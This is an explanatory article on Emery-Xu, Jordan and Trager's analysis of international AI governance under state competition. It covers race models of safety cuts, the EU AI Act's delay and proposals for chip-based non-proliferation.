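# Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager on the international governance of AI under competition between states

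## What the paper asks and how it classifies AI governance

International governance of artificial intelligence (AI) covers the rules, agreements and institutions by which states and other bodies try to control, across borders, how people build, share and use AI systems. The field borrows heavily from arms control, because AI has military as well as civilian uses, and a government that restrains its own laboratories may give a rival an advantage. By 2024 the United Nations had an advisory board on AI, the G7 had its "Hiroshima Process", and Britain and South Korea had each convened a global summit, but none of these could compel a major power to do anything.

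Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, ask which arrangements could work when states compete. Nicholas Emery-Xu was at the University of California, Los Angeles, Richard Jordan at Baylor University, and Robert Trager at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The journal *AI & Society* accepted the article in August 2024. The authors present no formal model. They argue from history and the incentives of states, and cite related work by Emery-Xu, Trager and others for the mathematics of technology races.

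Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager think the most feasible multilateral option is NPT+, named after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under NPT+, a few states keep the technology, accept norms on its use and compensate the states that go without. But no option dominates the others, and they think it is too early to choose. The abstract compares NPT+ with two alternatives: Verifiable Limits, which places checked limits on development that bind even the leading states, and International Monopoly, in which a single international body controls the most advanced AI. The main text adds a fourth possibility, hegemony, in which one actor gains control without the consent of the rest. They don't recommend hegemony, but include it because it could happen anyway, through economies of scale or a lead that keeps growing.

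### Risks, inputs and chokepoints

The paper is about transformative AI, meaning AI that can rapidly and irreversibly change an existing social or economic domain. Such AI need not have human-level general intelligence. Emery-Xu and colleagues grade transformative technologies by the depth and breadth of their effects. Nuclear weapons profoundly changed warfare but little else, while early information technology slightly changed most of the economy. They expect advanced AI to have both deep and broad effects, which makes regulation hard to time, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early rules may miss the real dangers, while late rules come after the technology has reached people who are less willing to accept them.

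Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager sort the dangers of AI by cause. Accident risks are unintended consequences of building or using a system, from a self-driving car that crashes to a future AI that pursues goals its makers did not want. Misuse risks come from people with bad intentions, who might fake a candidate's speech or design a pathogen. Structural risks come from the way a technology changes the incentives around it. If AI made a first strike look more promising, for example, war could become more likely even if every system worked as designed and nobody broke a law. The categories can overlap. The paper opens with a small drug company in North Carolina whose researchers used AI to search for toxic molecules and found 40,000 candidates within hours, including the nerve agent VX. The authors later count this as an accident, although the researchers were looking for toxins and the list would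 be useful to a poisoner. The structural category matters most for the argument because only an agreement that changes what states or firms stand to gain can address it, while ethics codes for engineers and punishments for culprits cannot.

Whether anyone could enforce such an agreement depends on the inputs to AI. Analysts identify three: algorithms, data and compute, which is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, used to train and run AI systems. Algorithms and data are easy to copy and steal, and in the United States, regulating software can also conflict with constitutional protection of speech. Chips, however, are physical objects, and in 2024 the computing for a frontier system cost on the order of 100 million dollars and few suppliers could provide it. Further up the supply chain, ASML was the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the most advanced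 chips require. A stage of production that depends on such an input is a chokepoint, because whoever controls the input can control, or at least monitor, everything downstream. The United States has aimed its export restrictions on China at these chokepoints.

Chips also give regulators a reason to intervene early. Far fewer actors can build an advanced system than can operate one, because training a system takes vastly more computing power than running it. A regulator who acts at the building stage therefore has fewer parties to watch. The authors add that this holds only if the risks that matter track the scale of computing and states such as China do not build a chip industry of their own.

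### Who enforces, and when

Emery-Xu and colleagues classify every governance arrangement by who primarily enforces it and the stage at which it is primarily meant to limit the technology. The enforcers can be subnational (professions, firms, nonprofits), national or supranational. The stages are development, proliferation (the spread of the technology to new holders) and deployment. This gives nine combinations, shown here with one example each.

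| Stage | Subnational | National | Supranational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Professional guardrails on research: the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA | Technology caps: the Biological Weapons Convention | International Verification: the Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Proliferation | Publication norms: Leó Szilard's success in 1940 in keeping the idea of a plutonium bomb out of print | Non-proliferation regime: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | International Monopoly: the failed Acheson–Lilienthal plan for atomic energy |
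| Deployment | Soft law: standards proposed through the Partnership on AI | National Standards: the EU AI Act | International Regulation: the World Trade Organization |

The columns record who enforces a rule, not who agreed to it, which is why two treaties and a European Union law appear under "national". Verifiable Limits takes up two cells of the top row because either states or an international agency may enforce the limits. Hegemony has no cell of its own, but it fits the monopoly cell, which the authors describe as a single actor with exclusive control, reached by accident or by design.

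How early to step in depends partly on how much one fears the technology. Acting at an earlier stage adds a safeguard, so those who see AI as an imminent danger want limits on development, while those who mainly see benefits would leave research alone and regulate use. The choice also depends on how sure each state is of its place in the race. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager borrow John Rawls's veil of ignorance, the idea that people who do not know their own position will choose rules that protect whoever comes off worst. Limits that bind everybody are therefore easiest to agree while nobody knows who is ahead. In an invented example, the winner of a race gets 10 and the loser nothing, while a treaty gives each side 6 because neither uses up resources on racing. A state with even odds expects 5 from the race and signs, but one that puts its chances at 80 percent expects 8 and refuses. The second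 state may still like a different kind of treaty, one that keeps newcomers out.

### When norms are enough

The choice of enforcer depends on a distinction from game theory. In a coordination problem, everyone wants to do what the others do. Two laboratories choosing a format for reporting accidents may each have a favourite, but both would rather use the same format than different ones. Once a professional body names one format and each laboratory expects the other to use it, neither gains by switching, so no one has to enforce the norm.

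In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose two developers can work carefully or hastily. If both are careful, each gets 3, and if both are hasty, each gets 1. If only one is hasty, it gets 4 and the careful one gets 0. Haste yields one unit more in either case, so an agreed norm of care will not survive without something to reinforce it. A reliable penalty of 2 for haste would make care the better choice. Colleagues' disapproval could have the same effect if it reduced the offender's payoff by more than the one unit gained from haste. The case against relying on norms therefore depends on the size of the penalty relative to the gain, and the authors believe that with transformative AI the gain will outweigh any penalty a profession can impose.

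Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager give two reasons for expecting the competitive game. Almost all current AI uses the same technique, deep learning, so commercial advances should carry over quickly to weapons. And if AI automates large parts of the economy, states will want the resulting growth as a source of power. Both are good reasons to think that states will want to be first, but they leave open whether rushing still benefits a state when it also raises the odds of a disaster that would hit that state. The formal race models address that question.

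### What professions can do

People most often cite the Asilomar conference of 1975 as the model for self-government by AI researchers. A selected group of scientists met in California to decide how to work safely with recombinant DNA, genetic material spliced together from different sources. A strict moratorium on the research preceded the meeting. The participants largely agreed on measures to contain the risks, their consensus shaped the field's standards, and the research went ahead, as intended from the start. Scientists in the field would not have accepted tighter restrictions, and some resented the ones they got. The organisers kept the agenda technical and avoided legal enforcement unless it was absolutely necessary, so that experts would restrain one another and politicians would stay out.

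Emery-Xu and colleagues admire this approach but list its drawbacks. The public had little say. The method also needs broad consensus, because peers cannot shun an offender if half the field sides with the offender, and it does not restrain people whose rewards come from outside the profession. They cite the birth of gene-edited babies as a failure of the regime. That criticism is a little unfair, since the births were reported in 2018, more than four decades after Asilomar, and involved a different technique. A closer comparison is the Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI, which was modeled on the original and held at the same venue. It produced a set of principles but no concrete measures to contain risk.

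Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager doubt that professional norms would hold against national rivalry. They point to Vienna in 1914, where workers marched for peace and bread on May Day and many of the same people marched against the Serbs on 1 August. One crowd in one city is thin evidence about engineers, but their own example of success supports the same conclusion. When Szilard persuaded the physicist Louis Turner not to publish, the silence kept a useful idea from Germany and required no sacrifice from Turner's own country, so it does not show that scientists would hold back something their government badly wanted. The authors conclude that professional governance works where a field agrees on its ends and where neither security nor profit outweighs the threat of sanction. Few countries have built nuclear weapons even as the barriers fell, and the authors credit much of that restraint to norms.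 They expect norms could also stabilise an AI regime over decades once states have set one up.

### National standards and the EU AI Act

National standards add the force of law. Officials in regulatory agencies write the rules, usually without much involvement from national leaders, and then harmonise them with their counterparts in like-minded countries, much as central bankers have done with capital requirements. A few countries can begin and others can join later. This works fairly well for deployment even when some countries stay out. If France protects its citizens' privacy and America does not, Americans bear most of the loss. It works less well for development, because a country that skips safety work to build a stronger system can leave the careful country weaker. Governments also write exemptions for themselves. Some laws against research on biological and chemical weapons let the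 state conduct it to develop countermeasures. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager think it significant that the European Union, the boldest regulator, is behind the United States and China in AI. The French company Mistral cited the need to catch up when it lobbied for looser rules on general-purpose systems.

The EU AI Act has since provided a partial test. It entered into force in August 2024, with its main duties for "high-risk" systems due to apply two years later. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, days before that deadline. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, credit and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices and toys.

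In the recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legislators justify the delay on the grounds that the technical standards companies need in order to comply were late, member states had been slow to set up their supervisory authorities, and keeping the old date risked a significant rise in costs. These official reasons do not include race pressure. The legislators mention competitiveness in a passage on firms that must satisfy two sets of product rules at once, but not as a ground for the delay.

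Politicians and reporters gave competition more prominence. The European Commission, in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026), tied the amendment to a simplification agenda meant to boost Europe's competitiveness. Mukherjee and Meijer (2025), in *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027*, reported for Reuters that the original proposal was also an attempt to head off criticism from Big Tech. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Council, Parliament agree to water down AI Act*, the simplification drive followed complaints from businesses that red tape made it harder to compete with American and Asian rivals. But the Council of the EU, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), counts ten simplification packages, including some on subjects far removed from any AI race, such as agriculture and chemicals.

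Commercial competition probably helped cause the delay, along with administrative lateness. The episode supports the paper's claim less than it seems to, because the postponed duties mostly govern deployment, the stage at which Emery-Xu and colleagues expect national standards to do well. The rules closest to development, those for general-purpose models and for the systemic risks of the largest ones, stayed on schedule, and the AI Office in Brussels gained powers to inspect companies and impose periodic penalties. The legislators also kept the high-risk regime. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates, complains that the changes are more cosmetic than real and only bought Brussels time. A government under strong pressure from a race would presumably have cut more of the rules, starting with those for frontier models.

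### Why civilian rules do not stop a military race

If national rules differ too much, states could agree on a common minimum and make access to markets depend on it. Trager, Harack and colleagues set out such a scheme in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), a year before the paper. An International AI Organization would certify that jurisdictions, rather than individual firms, meet agreed standards of oversight. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could refuse to sell those jurisdictions specialised chips. Aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering already have similar regimes. States could also make a country's own certification depend on its enforcing the bans against others. Governments would then have to act together to avoid enforcing the bans, which reverses the usual difficulty of coordinating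 enforcement.

The scheme deliberately excludes AI that states build under their direct authority for the military or the intelligence services. Trager and colleagues thought arms control desirable but slow, expected the serious risks to appear first in the private sector, and hoped that civilian institutions would serve as a testing ground for military ones. Emery-Xu and colleagues also see great promise in such rules for civilian AI, but deny that they can be the foundation of a security regime, because they neither restrict who may hold military AI nor monitor its development. The threat of losing customers abroad also puts no pressure on a defence ministry building a system for its own use, as it does on a software exporter. Refusing to sell chips would have more effect, since an army's data centre needs them as much as a company's does. However, the refusal would apply only to uncertified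 countries, and a major power could have its civilian industry certified while its armed forces continued to race for military AI.

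## Why competing states cut safety

Formal race models can show when a state still gains by rushing, even though a disaster would harm it too. In these models, a state faces a safety-performance tradeoff, the choice between putting effort into winning a technology race and into lowering the risk of disaster.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built an early model of the tradeoff between safety and speed in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). They used the term enmity for how much a competitor minds a rival's victory. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model as a game in which several competitors each choose, once, how much safety to give up. The best performer always wins, and its technology may then cause a disaster if it was built unsafely. Cutting safety improves a competitor's chance of winning, which gives the others a reason to cut theirs.

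### The model

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to this game and restrict it to two states. State i has a research capability x_i, which reflects such things as its GDP and military spending and stays fixed during the race. The state chooses a level of safety s_i between 0 and 1. Each unit of safety costs it a unit of performance:

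k_i = x_i − s_i

Its chance of beating state j depends on both performances:

Pr(i wins) = e^(m·k_i) / (e^(m·k_i) + e^(m·k_j))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m is the decisiveness of the race, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. If m is 0, each state has an even chance of winning regardless of performance. A state with a performance lead of 0.1 wins 52 percent of the time when m is 1, 73 percent when m is 10 and 99 percent when m is 50.

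The winner then puts the technology to use. With probability s_i this goes well, and otherwise there is a disaster that hits both states equally. Winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. If the rival wins safely, a state gets 1 − η, where η (the Greek letter eta) stands for enmity and lies between 0 and 1. A state with η = 1 would as soon have a disaster as a safe victory for its rival, while one with η close to 0 hardly minds who wins. The expected payoff of state i is therefore

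s_i·Pr(i wins) + (1 − η)·s_j·Pr(j wins)

The first term is the value of winning without a disaster, and the second is the smaller value of watching the rival do so.

### A race with no luck in it

In the simplest case, the race is fully decisive, meaning that the better performer always wins, and the states can see each other's capability. The leader's safety is then the capability gap divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. The laggard's safety is (1 − η) times the leader's.

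Suppose enmity is 0.9 and the gap is 0.09. If both states were fully safe, the leader would win and get 1, and the laggard would get 0.1. But the laggard could lower its safety to just under 0.91, overtake the leader and get about 0.91. The leader would then lower its own safety to get back in front, and the laggard would undercut it again. This stops only when the laggard's safety has fallen to 0.01, where winning is worth no more to it than losing. The leader can stay ahead with a safety level of 0.1, so it wins and causes a disaster nine times out of ten. On average, each state gets a tenth of what it would have had if both had been fully safe.

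| Gap in capability | Leader's safety, η = 0.9 | Chance of disaster, η = 0.9 | Chance of disaster, η = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.1 | 90% | 70% |
| 0.45 | 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.9 or more | 1 | 0% | 0% |

Enmity depends on the technology as well as on how the states feel about each other. Even bitter rivals would take few risks to be first with a slightly better fighter jet, since they would lose little by coming second. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also suppose that the United States would have accepted less danger in building the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain.

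The incentive to cut safety depends on how bad governments believe losing would be, and they could be wrong. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts many of the assumptions of those who want their country to race to AGI (artificial general intelligence), but concludes that racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's, because its expected downsides are much worse than they admit. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes an extreme case in which states see coming second as infinitely bad. They then rationally dismantle their safeguards, and the disaster risk they share no longer affects their choice between moving first and waiting. In the 2023 model that risk always affects the choice, which is why a leader with a large enough lead can be completely safe.

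### When luck matters

A state gains less by cutting safety when luck plays a larger part in who wins. Take two equally capable states with enmity of 0.9 and decisiveness of 2. If both are fully safe, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.55. If one state halved its safety, it would win 73 percent of the time, but half of its victories would end in disaster. Its expected payoff would fall to 0.39, so neither state cuts safety.

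Emery-Xu, Park and Trager give no general formula for races in which luck plays some part, but for exactly equal states one can work out the result from the payoffs. Each state chooses a safety level equal to 2 divided by the product of decisiveness and enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity of 0.9, the chance of disaster is zero until decisiveness reaches about 2.2, then rises to 56 percent at a decisiveness of 5 and 78 percent at 10.

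In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager use this result to explain why leading AI laboratories published their capabilities and still invested heavily in safety, contrary to what Armstrong's model would predict. When competitors are uncertain enough about how to make progress, they gain too little from cutting safety, even if they know they are close to each other.

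AI is probably no longer so uncertain. According to the 2023 paper, decisiveness should be high when a technology is an iteration of an existing one and it is clear how effort turns into results. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager note that many properties of language models follow reliably from scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it. This suggests a fairly decisive race, although decisiveness is hard to quantify for any technology. The assumption that every unit of safety reduces performance by one unit is also strong. Some safety work makes a system more reliable and therefore more useful, which makes the tradeoff weaker than in the model.

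### What states know about each other

In the 2023 model, whether rivals act more sensibly when they know more about each other depends on decisiveness. If each state knows only its own capabilities, a strong state expects to win and can be careful, while a weak one takes risks. The danger then comes from weak states that win. If capabilities are public, a weak state can see that it is hopelessly behind and stop cutting corners, but two states can also discover that they are close, which gives both a reason to cut corners.

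Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find that public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness and enmity are both high and the range of possible capabilities is wide enough. In their simulation, with enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, public knowledge becomes riskier at a decisiveness of about 6. At that level, the side with a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time.

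The size of the effect varies widely. For a fully decisive race with the same enmity and range of capabilities, the published formulas give about a 49 percent chance of disaster whether capabilities are public or private. If capabilities can lie anywhere between 0 and 3, the chance is 27 percent when they are public and 13 percent when they are private. Openness could therefore double the risk or barely change it, and nobody knows which range fits AI.

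States that do not know even their own capability are at least as safe as states that privately know theirs, because each has an even chance of being the laggard and cannot tell whether cutting corners would help it. This is a limiting case, since a real government has some idea of how good its scientists are, but it fits the veil-of-ignorance point that states behave better before they know their place in the race.

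Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager advise revealing capabilities early, while progress is uncertain, and being more careful about doing so once the path is clear. They also warn that hype can be dangerous in itself, because a state that wrongly believes progress to be rapid and certain will cut safety for no benefit. Their example, the excitement over large language models, now looks like a poor one.

In the model so far, only the winner can cause a disaster. In practice a losing state may run dangerous tests or deploy a worse system, so Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also let the loser's safety count. This raises the risk. Each state's caution now protects everybody, but its rival's carelessness can still ruin it, so it has less reason to be careful, much as countries underinvest in cutting carbon emissions. Suppose enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its capability. If the winner's and loser's safety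 affect the outcome equally, each state chooses 45 percent less safety than when only the winner's matters, unless in that case it would have chosen full safety even with slightly less reason to.

### The historical cases

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager illustrate the model with cases from the Cold War and the Second World War, including the missile gap. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The Soviets hoped that the Americans would give up. Instead, the United States believed it was behind, though it lacked reliable information, and built missiles rapidly. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000.

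The paper uses Sputnik to illustrate what happens when states learn publicly that they are close. Before the launch in October 1957, President Eisenhower gave speed a low priority in the American satellite programme, but afterwards he made it urgent. A launch attempt failed in December, and the first American satellite reached orbit in January 1958.

The Manhattan Project illustrates rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to forecast how long a bomb would take. Spending rose to 0.4 percent of GDP by 1944. The Trinity test went ahead although Edward Teller and some colleagues still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, which their calculations had shown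 to be improbable.

These stories make the mechanisms easier to understand, but they do not test the model. The authors chose the cases and decided which had a large gap or public information. They use the United States and the Soviet Union in October 1957 as an example both of a state that believes itself far behind and of two states that know they are close, so the classification depends heavily on how one describes the episode. Building a thousand missiles is also closer to accumulating existing arms, which the authors distinguish from racing for a new technology, and the number of missiles is weak evidence of how safely they were built. The authors concede in a note that the space race was probably less risky than many other technology races.

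In another note, which fits the model poorly, they cite Daniel Ellsberg for the claim that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. If fear of losing the race had been the main reason for taking risks, the scientists should have become more careful then. Institutional momentum, or the wish to use the bomb against Japan, may explain their conduct as well as the race does. Testing the model properly would require independent measures of capability, decisiveness and safety in many races, including some that ended without incident.

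### Is parity dangerous?

In the 2023 model, a decisive race between states that know each other's capability is more dangerous the closer they are in capability. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) reach a different conclusion in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which examines when states will deploy a technology before learning how to minimise its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. But if they are very hostile and the laggard's capability is not far below the leader's, the laggard will cut corners to gamble for an advantage while it is still behind. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up.

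For bitter rivals, the two models give opposite results on whether parity is more dangerous. In the fully decisive version of the 2023 model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, with enmity at 0.9, narrowing the capability gap from 0.45 to 0.09 raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 90 percent. In the model by Stafford and his co-authors, a hostile and capable state is more dangerous when it is behind than when it has drawn level. The models' different set-ups may partly explain this. In the 2023 model, each state chooses once, with a fixed capability, and in the basic version only the winner uses the technology. In the other model, a state can fall behind, catch up, or use an immature technology in the meantime.

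The disagreement matters for policy. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager fear that caps on development would keep rivals close together in the race, and hope that a large enough lead would deter others from entering it. Both views fit the 2023 model better than they fit a world in which a state that has fallen behind gambles out of anger.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a behavioural experiment in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. This makes it more believable that a lagging state would gamble, but it does not settle what happens to total risk when the gap closes, which is where the models differ. The laggard is the less careful state in the fully decisive 2023 model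 too. The results may also not carry over to governments, which face generals, voters and advisers that the participants did not.

Stafford and his co-authors also find that better safety technology can increase risk. States that are holding back from the riskiest technologies may be tempted to use them once they are safer, an effect known as risk compensation. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes the result as safety investment that raises risk by encouraging faster deployment of less mature systems. For example, suppose a system has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster if used, and states use it with a probability of 20 percent. The overall risk is 4 percent. If research halves the chance of disaster to 10 percent but the probability of use rises to 60 percent, the overall risk becomes 6 percent. Safety research can still be worthwhile, because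 it also lets states benefit from the technology more often, but it may not reduce the number of disasters on its own.

### Firms as a comparison

Companies face a similar choice. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI. If the same total resources are spread over a more fragmented industry, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

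The authors also identify a critical market size above which firms race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. In smaller markets, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. It is therefore hard to say in general whether limiting laboratories' resources would make them safer.

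Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that industry consolidation, resource regulation, binding commitments and the entry of a cautious public developer can each help in some circumstances. Governments have the legal power to impose most of these measures on firms. No comparable authority can force the United States and China to merge or to keep their commitments, so at the international level the model is more useful for explaining the problem than for finding remedies.

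### When retaliation comes too late

States that deal with each other repeatedly can sometimes keep promises without a higher authority to enforce them, because each expects the other to retaliate if it cheats. Both realist and liberal theories of international relations often rely on this reciprocity. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager doubt that it will work for transformative AI, because a single breach might make the cheater so powerful that nobody could punish it.

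In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation can depend on how much states value future rounds. The numbers here are illustrative and do not come from Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager's paper. In each round, a state gets 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 5 if it alone defects. A discount factor between 0 and 1 measures how much the next round counts compared with the present one. If any defection ends cooperation for good, a harsher response than the tit-for-tat they mention, a defector gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, while a state that keeps its word gets 3 each time. Cooperation then holds if the discount factor is at least 0.5.

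Now suppose that the first state to defect wins the contest permanently, so that it gets 5 in every later round as well. It does better than a cooperator in every round. Patience normally supports cooperation, but here no discount factor below 1 is high enough to make a state keep the agreement.

Real cases probably lie in between. If a defection has a 25 percent chance of winning permanently and otherwise brings retaliation, cooperation requires a discount factor of at least two-thirds. Once the chance reaches 50 percent, cooperation fails at any discount factor below 1. A breach can therefore undermine reciprocity without being certain to succeed, but it needs a substantial chance of giving the cheater a permanent lead. The atomic bomb did not give the United States such a lead, since its monopoly lasted only from 1945 until the Soviet Union caught up in 1949.

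The risk of disaster, by contrast, weakens the incentive to defect. Suppose a defection is certain to win permanently but carries a 40 percent chance of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing from then on. The defector's expected payoff falls from 5 to 3 in each round, which is no better than cooperating. If governments believed that hasty AI development was that dangerous to themselves as well as to others, they could have a reason to hold back even without a threat of punishment.

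An exchange may also work where mutual restraint fails. In *The IAEA Solution* (named after the International Atomic Energy Agency), Stafford and Trager model a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes enforce itself because each side would lose something by breaking it.

Secrecy makes lasting restraint harder. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in which two firms choose how fast to advance while facing a common risk of disaster. The firms race perpetually when the risk is low but not when it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. Private capabilities can be safer than public ones in a single, highly decisive race, but states that want to keep a bargain over many years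 need to know what the other side is doing.

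## Restricting who holds advanced AI

Great powers that cannot trust each other to show restraint may still agree to prevent everyone else from acquiring a technology. NPT+ relies on this shared interest. It limits possession to a small group, sets norms of use and compensates everyone else. For AI, Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the compensation could include access to finished systems through an API, which lets customers use a model over the internet without possessing it.

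### Why great powers prefer non-proliferation

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the states that already had nuclear weapons gave up little. The others promised not to build any and accepted invasive inspections in return for help with civilian nuclear power. A great power could therefore sign without losing its lead. It also had less to fear from cheating, because the tenth state to acquire a nuclear weapon changes the balance of power far less than the first.

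Monitoring is easier too, because inspectors can track goods that cross borders without looking inside every laboratory, and when only a few states could have committed a violation, it is easier to identify which one did. Some regimes do not need a treaty. The 42 states of the Wassenaar Arrangement informally exchange information and police transfers of weapons and their precursors, and a state that controls a chokepoint can act alone.

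Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the "Chips Act" as their example of a state acting alone. They say the United States uses it to exploit foreign firms' dependence on American chip-design software. They are confusing two measures. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 subsidises chip factories in the United States, while the Commerce Department controlled exports of advanced chips to China through separate rules issued that October. The argument still holds, but such rules are easier to weaken than a statute because a later administration can loosen them without a vote in Congress.

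### What wears such a regime down

Excluded states press for looser rules because they lose the civilian uses of the technology, and firms in the leading states do so because they lose customers. Both complain more as the danger seems to recede. After the Cold War, for example, CoCom, the strict Western system of export controls against the Soviet bloc, gave way to the weaker Wassenaar Arrangement.

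Major powers also shirk, because they have reasons to arm their friends, overlook those friends' violations and save money on the rewards and threats that keep other states compliant. The NPT held partly because the United States gave non-proliferation about the same priority as rebuilding Europe, and because its allies could rely on American protection instead of building their own bombs. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that states such as Ukraine may seek nuclear weapons as that arrangement weakens. Protection would be harder to offer for AI, because a promise of help against invasion would not reassure a country that mainly fears losing its industries to foreign AI.

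Even nuclear monitoring has failed at times, as when South Africa built its weapons undetected. AI is probably harder to monitor, except perhaps for the chips. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. It would enforce standards, such as distinct hardware or watermarks, that distinguish military AI from civilian AI. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid being shut out of lucrative markets. The standards would give monitors something to look for, although a defence ministry could still secretly use a system with civilian markings.

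### When restricting possession would be enough

NPT+ can last only if countries can benefit from AI without holding the technology or its dangerous inputs. If an economy runs on the same chips that train dangerous systems, its government will not agree to go without them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that state-of-the-art AI chips make up less than 1 percent of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. Controls on them would not affect phones or cars. But Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect that as AI agents take over human work, a country's economic power may come to depend on how many advanced AI chips it has. A country without chips could rent AI from abroad, but the supplier could cut off access.

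The case for NPT+ also depends on whether AI will make it easy to build weapons that cause large-scale destruction and cannot be defended against. If small groups could use such weapons, restricting the technology to a few holders would be necessary almost regardless of the drawbacks. But partial denial can backfire, because a state with serious enemies and too few chips may skimp on safety to make up for the shortage.

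Finally, the incentive to take risks has to level off, as it did with nuclear weapons. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after any attack, an extra warhead was worth little, so they could agree in the START treaties to limit deployed warheads. The NPT supported those limits by reducing the number of other nuclear powers that either side had to plan for.

A hypothetical example shows why levelling off matters. Suppose each state with advanced AI independently runs a 1 percent risk each year of causing a disaster. With ten such states, a disaster within 50 years is almost certain, and with two the chance is still 63 percent. If the yearly risk instead halves each year as the technology matures, the total risk is about 18 percent with ten states and 4 percent with two, however long they hold the technology. Limiting the number of holders helps in both cases, but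 it makes the world fairly safe only in the second. Emery-Xu and colleagues think AI could follow either path. Developers might learn to make one class of systems reliably follow their intentions, and the leading states might then see little reason to risk using other systems for a modest gain. Alternatively, each advance might make states more tempted to pursue the next one.

A regime that met all these conditions would still divide the world into haves and have-nots. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that this is probably unavoidable but reply that the haves can share the economic benefits, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does with nuclear technology. That would compensate the others for lost income, but they would still be dependent. Gomes (2026) notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that only 30 countries host public cloud regions with the processors AI needs. For most other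 countries, the practical way to have their own AI is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and adapt. If rich countries cut off access to these models without offering a supervised alternative, Gomes expects demand to move to informal channels and to providers outside Western regulation.

### A non-proliferation agreement for chips

Under NPT+, the leading states keep the technology because they already have it. Belfield's proposal softens the division between these states and the rest by making access conditional. Members of his "Secure Chips Agreement" would refuse to export large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips to any state that did not meet the safeguards of a new International AI Agency. A state that came into compliance could start buying again.

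The agreement would grow out of the existing export controls. Members would first give each chip an identity and record its transfers in a registry. Reports from six companies would be enough to start the registry. Members would then make the latest holder of each chip responsible for it and audit suppliers at random. Later chips would carry security features, including a location check that measures how long a chip takes to respond to a coded message. A chip far from its expected location would respond late. Members would use access to chips to enforce the agency's rules only in the final stage.

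Belfield thinks this is feasible because the supply chain is narrow. Each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. Chips also go out of date quickly, so a state could not evade a ban for long by stockpiling them. He admits that the agreement would encourage smuggling, annoy large importers such as Saudi Arabia and further antagonise China, though he points out that China already faces an outright ban and the agreement would give it a way out of it.

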